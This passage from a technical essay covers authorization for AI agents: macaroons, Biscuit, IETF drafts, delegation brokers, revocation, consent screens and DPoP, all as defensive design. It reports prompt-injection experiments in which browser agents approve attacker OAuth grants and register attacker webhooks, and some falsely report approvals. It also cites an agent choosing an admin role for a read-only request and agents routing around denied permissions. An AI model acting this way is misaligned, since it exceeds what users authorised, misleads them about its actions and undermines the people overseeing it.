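The bank computes the first line and gives the assistant's runtime the identifier and s0, which let the runtime pay anyone. The runtime then adds the caveat that limits payments to the supplier's account, using s0 as the key for the second line. It gives the payment agent the identifier, the caveat and s1, but keeps s0 to itself. Either the runtime or the payment agent could then add the caveat for the amount, as in the third line.

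Suppose the payment agent receives the version that ends in s1. To make a payment, it sends the bank the identifier, the caveat and s1 along with the request. The bank recomputes the chain from K and compares the result with the signature it received. If they match, the bank checks that the request names the payee in the caveat.

An attacker who controls the payment agent might try to delete the caveat. The bank would then see only the identifier and expect s0 as the signature. The payment agent has s1 but cannot feasibly work out s0, the secret key that produced it. Changing the account number also fails, because a signature for the new text requires s0. The attacker can add a second caveat that names their own account, since that requires only s1. But the bank enforces every caveat, and no payment can go to two payees, so the token would become useless.

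The assistant still has s0, however, so the caveat restricts only the payment agent. If the model writes the caveat and takes the account number from a forged email, the macaroon will be valid for the attacker's account, so ordinary software should add the caveat before any model handles the token.

To accept macaroons, the bank has to understand the word "payee" and refuse any macaroon with a caveat it doesn't recognise, because ignoring a caveat would give the token more authority than intended. Each service that checks macaroons needs the secret key K, and with K it could also create macaroons that have no caveats. This is acceptable when the bank issues and checks its own tokens, but much less so when several companies have to check the same one. A basic macaroon is also a bearer token, so anyone who steals it can use it within its caveats, unless one of those caveats ties it to the receiver's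 key.

### Biscuit and public keys

Biscuit is a later token format that uses public-key signatures to avoid sharing a secret. The issuer signs the first part of the token, called a block, with its private key. This block contains a new public key, and the holder receives the matching private key. To add a restriction, the holder creates a block containing the restriction and another new public key, signs it with the private key they received, and passes on the token with only the newest private key. Removing the restriction would require the previous private key, which the next holder never receives.

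A service needs only the issuer's public key to check a Biscuit token, so it can verify tokens without being able to create them. Biscuit also has a standard logic language for writing restrictions, whereas each service that accepts macaroons defines its own caveats. As with macaroons, the restrictions only have an effect if the service enforces them.

| | Token exchange | Macaroon | Biscuit |
|---|---|---|---|
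| Who makes the narrower token | The authorization server | Any holder | Any holder |
| Can the new token be wider than the old one? | Yes, if the server's policy allows it | No | No |
| What a service needs for checking | The server's public key, or a query to the server | The secret root key | The issuer's public key |
| Names of the agents in the chain | In the `act` fields, if the server includes them | Only if somebody adds them | Only if somebody adds them |

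### Where the standards stand

The main effort to apply existing standards to agents is *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers from OpenAI, Amazon Web Services, Okta and three other companies. It explains how to combine existing protocols and defines no new ones. The IETF's working group on workload identity, WIMSE, has since adopted the draft, and a working-group document called draft-ietf-wimse-aims replaced it in September 2026. AIMS stands for "Agent Identity Management System", the draft's name for everything that establishes an agent's identity and permissions. The document is still a draft, so its rules may change.

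The July 2026 text treats an agent as a workload, which is a running program with its own cryptographic identity. The agent uses OAuth to obtain permissions. Its access token identifies the agent in the `client_id` field and the user in `sub`, and services must consider both. Tools should not forward the agent's token to the services behind them, but can use token exchange to get their own. MCP similarly forbids servers to pass tokens on.

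The draft also covers access across organisations, which the invoice payment would need if the company and the bank ran separate authorization servers. The agent trades its token at the company's server for a signed grant, then presents that grant to the bank's server, which issues a token for use at the bank. Both servers take part in the decision, so the bank can allow less access than the company asked for.

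Kasselman and colleagues do not specify how to translate a user's task into a list of permissions, which they expect to happen in a planning step before the agent asks for access. A company could therefore follow the draft closely and still give the payment agent a token that allows any payment to anyone. The draft cites neither macaroons nor Biscuit.

The draft recommends transaction tokens, which come closer to limiting authority to a single action. A separate IETF draft describes them, and they are meant for use inside an organisation. When the bank receives a payment request, several internal programs may handle it, including a fraud check and the ledger. If they pass along the original access token, an attacker who finds it in a log file could start a new payment for a larger sum. The first program can instead exchange it for a short-lived transaction token that contains the user's identity,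 the amount and a unique transaction number. An attacker can't use that token as an access token, reuse it for another transaction or change the amount. This protects the payment only after the request reaches the bank, so it doesn't correct a wrong account number in the assistant's request.

*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), an individual draft from May, would extend the format to chains of agents. The fields for the user and the original agent stay fixed for the whole transaction. A new field, `agentic_ctx`, records the current agent and the number of steps so far, and the token service updates it whenever another agent takes over.

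The `act` field therefore works differently here than in a token exchange. Suppose the bank uses its own agent to check for fraud. In an RFC 8693 chain, the fraud agent would become the outermost actor. In Raut's format, `act` would still identify the agent that brought the request to the bank, and the fraud agent would appear only in `agentic_ctx`. A program that expected one format and received the other could apply its rules to the wrong agent. Counting the `client_id` field in the WIMSE draft, an agent's name could be in any of three places. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common way to represent actors because existing specifications define none that works across these kinds of token.

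Longer chains across several companies have even less support. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) argues that existing mechanisms were designed for a single organisation's systems and a small number of steps. Work on attenuation for agents is also at an early stage. On 5 September 2026, Rafael Asor announced on an IETF mailing list a revised proposal for verifiable attenuated delegation. It was an individual draft that no working group had adopted.

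### A broker for agents and sub-agents

For *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) built a small system that combines several of these mechanisms. Both work for VotalAI, which sells LLM Shield, an access-control product for agents. Their paper includes a section on LLM Shield, but they tested a separate program, which they have not released.

They began with eight requirements for passing authority between agents:

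- every step is traceable to a human's grant
- each step can only narrow the authority
- each token works only for its receiver
- tokens are short-lived
- keys change automatically
- revocation takes effect promptly
- a tamper-evident log records every privileged action
- software outside the model makes the access decisions

LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three widely used toolkits for building agents, met none of these by default. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model and inspected the code of the other two. Their result agrees with the audit in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, which also covered LangGraph. Developers can add the missing checks, and the toolkits aren't presented as authorization systems.

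The fourth framework the paper rated was MCP, based on its July 2026 specification. MCP got credit for short-lived tokens and partial credit for five other requirements, but it had no rule for narrowing authority at each step and no complete log. These ratings are somewhat rough, since a second table in the paper, which rates standards instead of frameworks, gives MCP partial credit for the log but none for key rotation or revocation. The lack of a narrowing rule is a firmer finding because both tables agree on it.

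Dantuluri and Sundi then wrote a broker, a program that sits between the agents and their tools. To delegate a task, an agent requests a new token from the broker. The broker copies the existing restrictions, adds those for the sub-task and signs the result with a key that no agent has. Every tool call also goes through the broker, which checks that the signature is valid, that nobody has revoked the token, that the right agent is using it and that the call satisfies the restrictions.

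In 2,000 simulated cases, an attacker took over a sub-agent in an environment with 8,100 possible actions, each a combination of a tool and something to use it on. The compromised sub-agent could take all 8,100 actions in every case when it had a copy of the main agent's token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker.

Both numbers follow from the setup, in which the copied token permitted everything and the average sub-task consisted of 1.5 actions. The simulation therefore mainly confirms that the broker applies its restrictions correctly. It doesn't show how much a company would gain, because real tokens rarely permit everything and real sub-tasks may be hard to describe so precisely. More generally, the sub-agent's access depended on its task and not on the size of the environment, so a company could add a thousand tools without giving the payment agent any new permissions.

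The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its design, such as removing a restriction or using a token derived from a revoked one, and rejected all 200,000 forged or altered tokens. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, which is fast enough to run on every call, although a real broker would add network delays. Dantuluri and Sundi have not yet tested the broker with a live model or connected it to any of the four frameworks.

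The paper's claim that the broker blocks a confused deputy needs qualification, because the broker has no information about what the user intended. An agent that used its own valid token for an action within the restrictions would pass all four checks. The blocked action must therefore have been outside the grant, although the paper doesn't describe it.

In the invoice example, a broker with the right restrictions would stop the payment agent from paying 50,000 euros or reading the mailbox. It would still allow a payment of 1,240 euros to a forged account if the assistant had put that account number in the sub-task. Each token is narrower than the last, but an attacker who controls the assistant can choose what the payment agent's token permits, within the limits of the assistant's own permissions.

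### Expiry and the number of calls

An access token stops working when it expires, even if no one has noticed a problem. Kasselman and colleagues recommend short lifetimes partly for this reason and describe them as an alternative to explicit revocation. Vaults can issue other short-lived secrets on the same principle.

A lifetime that is short for a person may be long for an agent. If an agent works in steps, the number of calls it can make with one token is roughly:

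```
calls = (token lifetime / time per step) × calls per step
```

Dantuluri and Sundi say a model takes hundreds of milliseconds to seconds to respond. If one step, including the service's reply, takes two seconds and produces one call, the agent can make 150 calls in five minutes. At half a second per step, it can make 600. Many runtimes also let a model request several calls at once, and ten calls per two-second step would give 1,500.

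An agent that can run code could write a short loop that sends requests without calling the model each time. The speed of the service would then limit how many requests the agent could send. At 50 requests per second, it could send 15,000 before a five-minute token expired.

Even at the slowest of these rates, a token with no limit on payees or on the number of payments would allow 150 payments of 1,240 euros, a total of 186,000 euros. Cutting the lifetime to one minute, as in an example in the RFC, would still allow 30 payments. Short lifetimes work well against someone who finds an old token in a log, but they do little against an agent that is already misusing a fresh one. Limiting the token to one payment would help far more.

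Token lifetimes also fit poorly with how long agents run. According to IDPro's *Assembly Required*, most agent instances run for seconds or minutes, and some for hours or days. A token may therefore still be valid after the agent that received it has finished. But an agent that runs for a full day needs 288 consecutive five-minute tokens, so its runtime has to keep obtaining new ones.

### Refresh tokens that outlive the task

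A refresh token is a common way to do this, and it can extend the agent's authority well beyond the task. Paying the invoice takes perhaps a minute, but if the runtime keeps the refresh token, it can get another access token for payments the next day, when the user has nothing left to pay.

Jones and colleagues expect that a server will not normally issue a refresh token when a client exchanges one temporary token for another. They allow it when the client needs access after the original credential has expired, for example when the user is offline. A refresh token may therefore suit an agent that pays invoices overnight, but a sub-agent that makes one payment does not need one.

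Tokens usually expire at a set time, whether or not the task is complete. The runtime could delete its tokens when the task ends, but the authorization server can't rely on a compromised agent to do so. The task record in the *OAuth Mission* draft would help, but somebody still has to revoke the approval unless the record has its own end date.

### How fast revocation takes effect

Revocation means withdrawing a token before it expires. How fast it takes effect depends on how the service checks tokens. Some tokens contain all the information the service needs, so the bank can verify the signature without contacting anyone, but it won't learn of a revocation unless somebody tells it. With other tokens, the bank asks the authorization server whether the token is still valid. This is called introspection. If the bank asks on every request, a revocation takes effect with the next one. If it stores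 the answer for a minute to save time, the agent may be able to keep using the token for up to another minute.

Revoking a token does not necessarily revoke a second token obtained from it through token exchange. Jones and colleagues leave that choice to each implementation. Suppose the payment agent gets its five-minute token at 10:00:50, and at 10:01:00 the user sees something odd and revokes the assistant's token. If the revocation doesn't carry over and the bank checks tokens without contacting the authorization server, the payment agent can continue until 10:05:50, making 145 more calls at a rate of one every two seconds. If it also has a refresh token that the revocation doesn't reach, it can continue even longer.

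The WIMSE draft relies on notifications to close this gap. A service can subscribe to messages about revoked sessions, suspected token theft and similar events. Once it receives one, it must stop accepting the affected tokens and enforce the change "without undue delay". The draft sets no maximum delay, and subscribing is optional. A company that wants to know how quickly it could stop an agent would have to test each service the agent uses.

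The broker in *Delegation Without Trust* avoids most of the delay because every call passes through it. When someone revokes a token, the broker rejects that token and all tokens derived from it on the next call. However, a company has to route all its agents' calls through the broker, which is hard to arrange when the services belong to other companies.

Macaroons allow something similar at a single service. All copies of a macaroon carry the same identifier, so the bank can disable both the assistant's version and the payment agent's narrower one by refusing "payment authority 7731". To disable only the payment agent's version, the bank would need a caveat that distinguishes it from the others. Biscuit gives each block its own revocation identifier, so a service can reject the payment agent's token and anything derived from it while the assistant's token keeps working.

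## Consent when the agent can press the button

Narrow tokens limit what an agent can do with its existing access, but not which requests for new access it can approve. If the invoice assistant approves the request from the attacker's "new billing portal", the attacker's application gets its own token, which isn't subject to the restrictions on the assistant's tokens.

This kind of approval happens on a consent screen, where the authorization server lists the application requesting access, the account and the permissions, next to an approve button. The screen is meant to confirm that the account holder has seen the request and agrees to it. But the server can't verify who pressed the button. It receives a web request with a session cookie and treats the cookie as proof that the account holder did.

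Attackers exploited consent screens before agents could browse the web. In consent phishing, an attacker registers an application with a provider and lures a signed-in person to the provider's genuine consent screen. If the person approves, the application gets its own token without needing a password. Advice about spotting fake login pages doesn't help because the page is real, and changing the password afterwards may not cancel the token. The attacker still needs a person to press the button. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) measured how often a browser agent would press it instead.

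### Genuine forms and forged requests

A browser agent reads web pages as text and acts on them by clicking and typing. Any site where the user is signed in in that browser treats the agent's requests as the user's own.

Websites' defences against requests that a user didn't intend are designed to stop forged requests and disguised pages, not an agent using the genuine page. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page makes the user's browser send a request to another site, such as a bank, and the browser automatically attaches that site's cookie. Sites commonly prevent this by requiring a random value from the genuine form, which the malicious page can't read, but an agent can open the form and submit it with the correct value. In clickjacking, an attacker embeds the genuine page invisibly in another page so that the user clicks on it unknowingly. Sites can forbid embedding, but an agent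 opens the page directly.

Browsers also stop a script on one site from reading pages on another. The agent gets around this because it reads a page on one site and then acts on another. Hossen treats this as a confused deputy problem, in which the agent acts with the authority of the signed-in session but the page determines what it acts on.

### Two kinds of unwanted access

Hossen ran the tests on a local server that imitated several separate sites. In one scenario, the user asks for a summary of a page about a billing export. According to a two-sentence note on the page, the export is blocked until someone clears an "access review", and the reader should choose the "default positive option". A link on the page leads to a consent screen on another site, where an application called Billing Export Helper requests access to the user's account. An attacker could prepare such a request by starting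 an OAuth flow for their own application and leaving the approval to the agent.

The other scenario involves a webhook, an address to which a service sends notifications about an account. The user asks the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide, and the attacker's note in the guide lists an outside address to register. The user has delegated the setup but has not chosen who will receive the company's billing events. A real service would keep sending those events to the attacker's address long after the agent had finished.

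The agents used browser-use, an open-source framework, with Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5. The server recorded every approval and registration itself, so the results don't rely on what the agents reported. The server issued no tokens and sent no events.

| What the user's task authorised | Defence | Runs in which the access change went through |
|---|---|---|
| No access change | None | 73 of 73 |
| No access change | Instruction to the model (Claude Haiku 4.5, consent scenario only) | 7 of 10 |
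| No access change | Check at the service | 0 of 70 |
| The access change on the page | Check at the service | 73 of 73 |
| Access to a different account from the one on the page | Check at the service | 0 of 13 |

The 73 undefended attacks consisted of 53 consent approvals and 20 webhook registrations. In another 92 runs, a harmless note replaced the attacker's and no agent sent a request to approve or register anything, so the agents were not sending such requests by habit.

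The notes presented the access change as part of the work and contained no instructions to ignore the agents' tasks. The agents reported the change to the user as progress. The consent screen showed a permission with "privileged" in its name, and one version also had text asking the reader to review the details before approving. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the request in all ten undefended runs with that version.

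In the second row, the model was instructed that page text was untrusted and that only the user's task could authorise an approval. With the same instruction, only 1 attack in 10 succeeded on an earlier version of the pages. But that version marked the attacker's note as untrusted in the page's code and used the term "OAuth consent", so the model had hints that a real attacker would leave out. Both rates are rough. With ten runs, 7 in 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%.

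The undefended attacks' perfect success rate also depends on the model and the wording. On the earlier pages, the older gpt-5.4 approved access in 4 of 10 runs, and a vaguer note in small print worked in 4 of 10 runs on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in none on gpt-5.4.

Newer models may resist better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test by an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, of 72 prompt injection scenarios. Without extra safeguards, the attacks succeeded an average of 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The firm had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, with goals such as data theft and financial fraud. The figures suggest that current models would approve fewer requests than the models Hossen tested, but they don't measure this attack.

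### Checking the approval at the service

The check in the table is called the authority envelope gate. The envelope is a list of the access changes that the user's task authorises, and the service receives it before the agent opens any page. For a consent request, the list names the application and the account, and for a webhook, it gives the exact address. When an approval arrives, the service compares it with the list:

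```
task:      summarise the billing export page
envelope:  (empty)
request:   Billing Export Helper, access to Billing Workspace
result:    refused
```

Text on a page can change what the agent asks for but not the list. In all 70 attack runs with the gate, the agent sent the request and the service refused it. Some agents tried again, sending 103 requests between them.

In the last row of the table, the user's task named the account "Billing Workspace Archive", but the page was for granting access to "Billing Workspace". Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the approval in all five of its runs, and the gate blocked it each time. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch in all eight of its runs and submitted nothing. A gate that checked only the application's name would have allowed the five approvals.

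The 70 refusals are weaker evidence than they seem. The attack tasks authorised nothing and the gate covered the only route to an approval, so working code would refuse every request. The tests with authorised requests and the wrong account are more informative because the gate had to tell requests apart.

Even there, it had a correct list to work from. In some runs Hossen wrote the list by hand. In others, a program extracted it from the task, but the program recognised only the two authorised wordings used in the experiment and returned an empty list for any other. Real users phrase requests in many ways, and software that interprets them will make mistakes. The list also left out scopes, so an application the user wanted to connect could have asked for more permissions than the user expected.

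The test server had no login and didn't require the user to authenticate again before approval. A service that required a fingerprint or a hardware key at that point might have stopped the agents without a gate.

To use the gate, a service would need to know that an agent is driving the session and receive the list through a channel the agent can't write to. A company that runs agents on its own applications controls both sides and could arrange this fairly easily, but an outside provider would need a standard way to receive the list. The gate would also refuse legitimate webhooks when the task is vague. "Complete any pending setup tasks", for example, produces an empty list, so the user would have to repeat the request with the webhook's address. The experiment didn't measure how often this would happen, because every address in its guides belonged to the attacker.

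The gate works well for paying an invoice. The task never requires giving a new application access to the mailbox, so the list of permitted grants is empty, and the mailbox provider could refuse the "billing portal" access without any information about invoices.

The attack can still continue after a refusal. In 49 of the 53 consent attacks that the gate stopped, the agent's final answer passed the attack on to the user by advising them to approve the access review. A user who followed that advice would have given the approval that the gate had stopped the agent from giving. In two other runs, the agent falsely reported that it had approved the access. A service should therefore tell the user about a refusal directly rather than rely on the agent to do so.

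### How MCP clients collect scopes

An agent can also gain new authority through ordinary error handling. Under the Model Context Protocol, when a client's token lacks a scope that an operation needs, the server should refuse with the error `insufficient_scope` and name the required scopes. A client acting for a user should then start step-up authorization, in which it combines the scopes it has already requested with the new ones, asks for a token that covers them all, and retries the operation.

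The client includes the old scopes because the server's refusal may list only what the current operation needs. A token with just those scopes would solve the immediate problem and break whatever the client was able to do before. But the list never gets shorter. Suppose the invoice assistant uses an accounting server for three tasks in a row:

```
read an invoice            invoices:read
pay it                     invoices:read payments:write
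fix a supplier's address   invoices:read payments:write suppliers:write
```

If the user then asks which invoices are overdue, the assistant needs only `invoices:read`, but its token still lets it make payments and edit supplier records. An attacker's email could now get the assistant to put a forged account number in the supplier's record and then pay the invoice, so checking the number against the record would no longer reveal the forgery.

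Each step-up can still follow the specification's advice to request only necessary scopes, since the current operation needs the new scope. Unneeded scopes accumulate because nothing in the flow removes them when a task ends. The rule for combining scopes also includes any the client previously requested, even if the user didn't grant them, so a scope the user once declined could appear in the next request.

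Text injected into an email can also start this process by leading the assistant to call the payment function. If the token doesn't allow payments, the server refuses the call and returns the scope the client needs to request. The user, or an agent with control of the user's browser, then sees a consent screen. The specification recommends limiting retries, which prevents endless loops but doesn't prevent a single approval. A client could avoid accumulating permissions by starting each task with a fresh, minimal token, though the user might then have to approve more requests.

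Agents sometimes choose excessive permissions even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic describes an incident in its own offices in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control. An automated check blocked the command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents also try alternative paths after a user denies a permission request, and describes this as deliberate design.

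### Approval on a separate device

One way to stop an agent from pressing the consent button is to put the button on a device the agent can't control. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter et al., 2021) defines a protocol for this, known as CIBA. The OpenID Foundation also has a version for financial services, intended for cases such as a customer authorising a payment at a fuel station.

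For the invoice, the assistant's runtime sends the request straight to the authorization server, along with something that identifies the user. The server contacts the user's phone, where the user logs in and approves or declines, so the approval never passes through the browser that the agent controls. If the user approves, the runtime gets the token by polling the server or waiting for a notification.

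This works only if the second channel is separate. Hossen cites a 2025 disclosure by the browser company Brave about Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Instructions in a public comment led Comet's agent to read a one-time password from the user's mailbox and post it as a reply. A code sent by email therefore does not stop an assistant that can read the mailbox. Using separate devices also introduces other attacks. *Best Current Practice for Security of Cross-Device Flows*, written by Kasselman, Fett and Skokan and published by the IETF, gives guidance on them.

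The user also has to see what they are approving. CIBA lets the client send a short text, called a `binding_message`, that appears on both devices. It mainly shows that the two screens belong to the same transaction, for example with a matching code. The message is optional, and Fernandez and colleagues don't require it to describe the payment. ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity scheme, requires the message for one type of request and uses it to state the purpose.

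A stated purpose isn't reliable when the client is an agent's runtime. If the model can influence the text, the phone could display "Pay invoice, 1,240 euros" while the token permits payments to anyone. The authorization server should generate the displayed text from the structured details that the bank will enforce.

CIBA can also require a secret code known to the user before the server sends anything to the phone. This makes it harder for a stranger who knows the user's email address to flood them with requests. If the user has saved the code in the assistant's runtime, a compromised assistant can still flood them.

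Showing the payment details on the user's phone doesn't correct a forged account number from an attacker's email. The number will appear next to the right supplier and the right amount. The bank could add a fact that the attacker's email can't change, such as a warning that the payer has never paid this account before. The user could then phone the supplier on a number from an old contract.

### How readily people approve

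Approval on a phone puts the decision in front of a person, but people approve most requests. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone proves little. The company therefore paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

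Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, and the testers had no projects of their own to lose. But other evidence also points to fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear.

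Asking for approval less often doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on every action approved 40.3% of those seven. Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and saw about 11 prompts instead of 18. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The comparison isn't fully random, because Yan added participants to the second group later and its members saw only the prompts their rules produced. Perhaps setting rules made people in the second group feel they had already been careful.

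The content of the prompt seems to matter more. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who each decided on six harmless and six unsafe requests. In one example, the user wants to send an auditor only summary totals, but injected text has led the agent to put raw invoice data in the file.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
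|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

A phone that shows the payee and the amount corresponds roughly to the second row. Two thirds of the unsafe requests looked harmless unless the reviewer knew what the agent had done earlier, which limited how much exact details could help. The difference between the last two rows may be due to chance, according to the researchers' analysis, but the overall trend suggests that people make better decisions when they see where a request's contents came from. For the invoice, the prompt could state that the account number comes from an email received that morning and differs from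 the one in the supplier's record.

Such a statement has to come from software that records what the agent actually did, because people rarely question the agent's own account. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people complete tasks with assistants that an attacker had compromised. Of those given only a general warning at the start, 8.6% noticed anything unusual, compared with 25.0% of those interrupted by an alert when the output looked suspicious. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper gives two different breakdowns of how many people saw each warning, but most people missed the deception even with the alert. Technical professionals did slightly worse than everyone else.

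Users appear to read some requests more carefully than others. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. Some of the plan rejections are surely about quality rather than safety. Still, people might review payments more carefully if a company asked them to approve each payment run once, with new payees marked, instead of sending a phone prompt for every invoice.

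## Tokens bound to a key

A thief can use even a narrow token for an approved payment if it is a bearer token, because the bank can't tell the thief from the assistant's runtime.

A sender-constrained token is meant to be useless to such a thief, because the bank accepts it only with proof that the sender holds a particular private key. The runtime generates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and shares the public one. It signs data with the private key, and the bank checks the signature with the public key. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. Engineers call this proof of possession. The runtime sends the token to the bank with every request, but it never has to send the private key.

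*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) notes that tokens have leaked through unexpected flaws, such as the Heartbleed bug in widely used encryption software. It also reports that restricting tokens to one audience has proved too cumbersome for many deployments. Binding a token to a key can also stop a thief from using a stolen bank token at the bank itself, which an audience restriction can't.

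### Why Token Binding failed

The IETF standardized an earlier attempt, Token Binding, in 2018 (RFCs 8471 to 8473). A browser would create a separate key for each site and prove over the encrypted connection that it held the key. The site would tie its cookies and tokens to that key, so a copied cookie would be useless in another browser.

Chrome dropped the feature as the IETF was finishing the standards. Chromium's *Intent to Remove* (2018), a notice from the open-source project behind Chrome, drew protests from people who had worked on the idea. Brian Campbell, a co-author of both OAuth standards described below, wrote that he would "respectfully ask (or maybe beg)" for the decision to be reconsidered. The feature had never been on by default, and Chromium found that browsers attempted it in fewer than 0.01% of HTTPS requests. In the same discussion, a defender of the removal argued that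 Chrome did not try to protect against malware on the user's computer, the threat people cited most often. Browser extensions and developer tools also relied on cookies that work for whoever holds them.

text/plain's *Protecting Auth Tokens* (2023), a blog post by a Microsoft manager who had been responsible for networking in the Edge browser, describes the practical problems. Chromium's version kept each key in an ordinary file next to the cookies, so malware could steal both. The obvious remedy was a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that signs data without releasing the key, but some of these chips were so slow that they could delay a page by dozens of seconds. Edge used a protected area of Windows 10 instead and limited the feature to sites chosen by an administrator. Many web servers still didn't support it. It also failed behind proxies that decrypt traffic to inspect it, which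 are most common in the highly regulated companies that wanted Token Binding most. Microsoft removed it in Edge 130.

These were mostly deployment problems, since browsers, web servers and the software for encrypted connections all had to change together. The two methods now standardised for OAuth require less coordination.

### Certificates and mutual TLS

The TLS protocol encrypts connections to `https` addresses. In the opening exchange, called the handshake, the server normally presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. In mutual TLS, the client does the same.

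*OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (RFC 8705), by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, uses this handshake to bind tokens. The runtime connects to the authorization server with its certificate and asks for a token. The server hashes the certificate, producing a short value that is in practice unique to it, and puts the hash in the token. When the runtime later connects to the bank, it must use the same certificate. The bank hashes the certificate from the handshake and refuses the request if the result differs from the hash in the token. A thief could copy the certificate, which is public, but couldn't complete the handshake without the private key.

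The runtime can issue its own certificate rather than get one from a recognised authority, because the bank only needs to know that the same key holder is back.

Mutual TLS fits best where one operator controls both ends of the connection. The token arrives only after the handshake, so the bank has to decide whether to ask for a certificate before it sees what kind of token the client has. Web browsers tend to show users a confusing selection window when asked for a certificate, so banks would probably use a separate address for clients with certificate-bound tokens. When the runtime renews its certificate, the tokens bound to the old one stop working. A runtime whose certificate lasts an hour would need new tokens every hour.

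Proxies also cause problems. A bank often ends the encrypted connection at a load balancer, which must pass the certificate details to the payment service. Campbell and colleagues leave the method to the operator. If the company routes outgoing traffic through a proxy that decrypts it, the bank receives a connection from the proxy, without the runtime's certificate.

### One payment with DPoP

DPoP, defined in RFC 9449, moves the proof from the connection into the request itself. To pay the invoice, the runtime first generates a key pair. It then asks the authorization server for a token and attaches a signed statement, called a DPoP proof, that contains the public key. The server checks the proof and issues a token that includes a hash of the public key, known as its thumbprint:

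```
{
  "sub": "finance-user",
  "aud": "bank-payments",
  "scope": "payments:write",
  "exp": 1791331500,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "(thumbprint of the runtime's public key)" }
}
```

For the payment, the runtime creates a second proof and sends it to the bank along with the token:

```
POST /payments HTTP/1.1
Host: bank.example
Authorization: DPoP (access token)
DPoP: (signed proof)

{ "amount": "1240.00", "currency": "EUR",
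  "payee_account": "NL00BANK0123456789" }
```

Decoded, the proof has a header and a payload, both covered by the runtime's signature:

```
{
  "typ": "dpop+jwt",
  "alg": "ES256",
  "jwk": "(the runtime's public key)"
}
{
  "jti": "5d1c7e90-3f42-4b8a-9a61-2c0e8f7b1d35",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://bank.example/payments",
  "iat": 1791331210,
  "ath": "(hash of the access token)",
  "nonce": "(a value the bank recently issued)"
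}
```

The bank first confirms that the proof is well formed and uses an acceptable type of signature. The table lists the checks that tie the proof to this request.

| Part of the proof | The bank's check | What the check prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | It verifies with the public key in the proof | Changing any field after signing |
| `htm` and `htu` | They match the request's method and address | Using a proof made for the balance page to make a payment |
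| `iat` | The proof is recent | Using an old proof |
| `jti` | The bank has not seen this identifier before (optional) | Sending the same proof twice |
| `ath` | It matches the hash of the token in the request | Using the proof with a different token |
| `nonce` | It matches a value the bank recently issued (optional) | Preparing proofs far in advance |
| `jwk` | Its thumbprint matches the one in the token | Using the token with a different key |

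Suppose a thief has copied only the token. The thief can generate a new key pair and sign a proof with the right method, address, time and token hash. The signature will verify, because the proof contains the thief's own public key, and the bank would give the thief a nonce like any other client. Only the last check fails, because the token holds the thumbprint of the runtime's key, not the thief's. The thief can't replace the thumbprint, because any change to the token would invalidate the authorization server's signature.

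The thief could also leave out the proof and present the token as an ordinary bearer token. A bank that supports DPoP must refuse it, but one that doesn't would most likely ignore the thumbprint and accept the token, as Fett and colleagues acknowledge. This lets companies introduce DPoP gradually, though it adds no protection at services that don't support it.

If the assistant gives the payment agent a copy of its bound token, the copy won't work without the assistant's private key. The payment agent has to get a token bound to its own key, for instance through a token exchange. The authorization server can narrow the permissions when it issues that token.

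### Nonces and proofs made in advance

The runtime sets the time in the proof, so anyone who controls the runtime can create proofs dated in the future. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who creates proofs on a monitored office computer, copies them to another machine and uses them later, outside the bank's audit controls. Proofs used this way show only that somebody once had access to the key.

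The nonce prevents this. When a request arrives without one, the bank refuses it with the error `use_dpop_nonce` and supplies an unpredictable nonce. The runtime puts the nonce in a new proof and tries again. Nobody could have signed that value in advance, so the proof must be recent. The bank can include the next nonce in a successful response, so the runtime's next request doesn't have to be refused first.

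Even without nonces, the token hash limits a proof made in advance to one access token, so the proof becomes useless when that token expires. A thief with a refresh token and a prepared proof might obtain a new access token, but could not have prepared a proof for that new token before it existed. Fett and colleagues therefore advise services that don't use nonces to avoid long-lived tokens.

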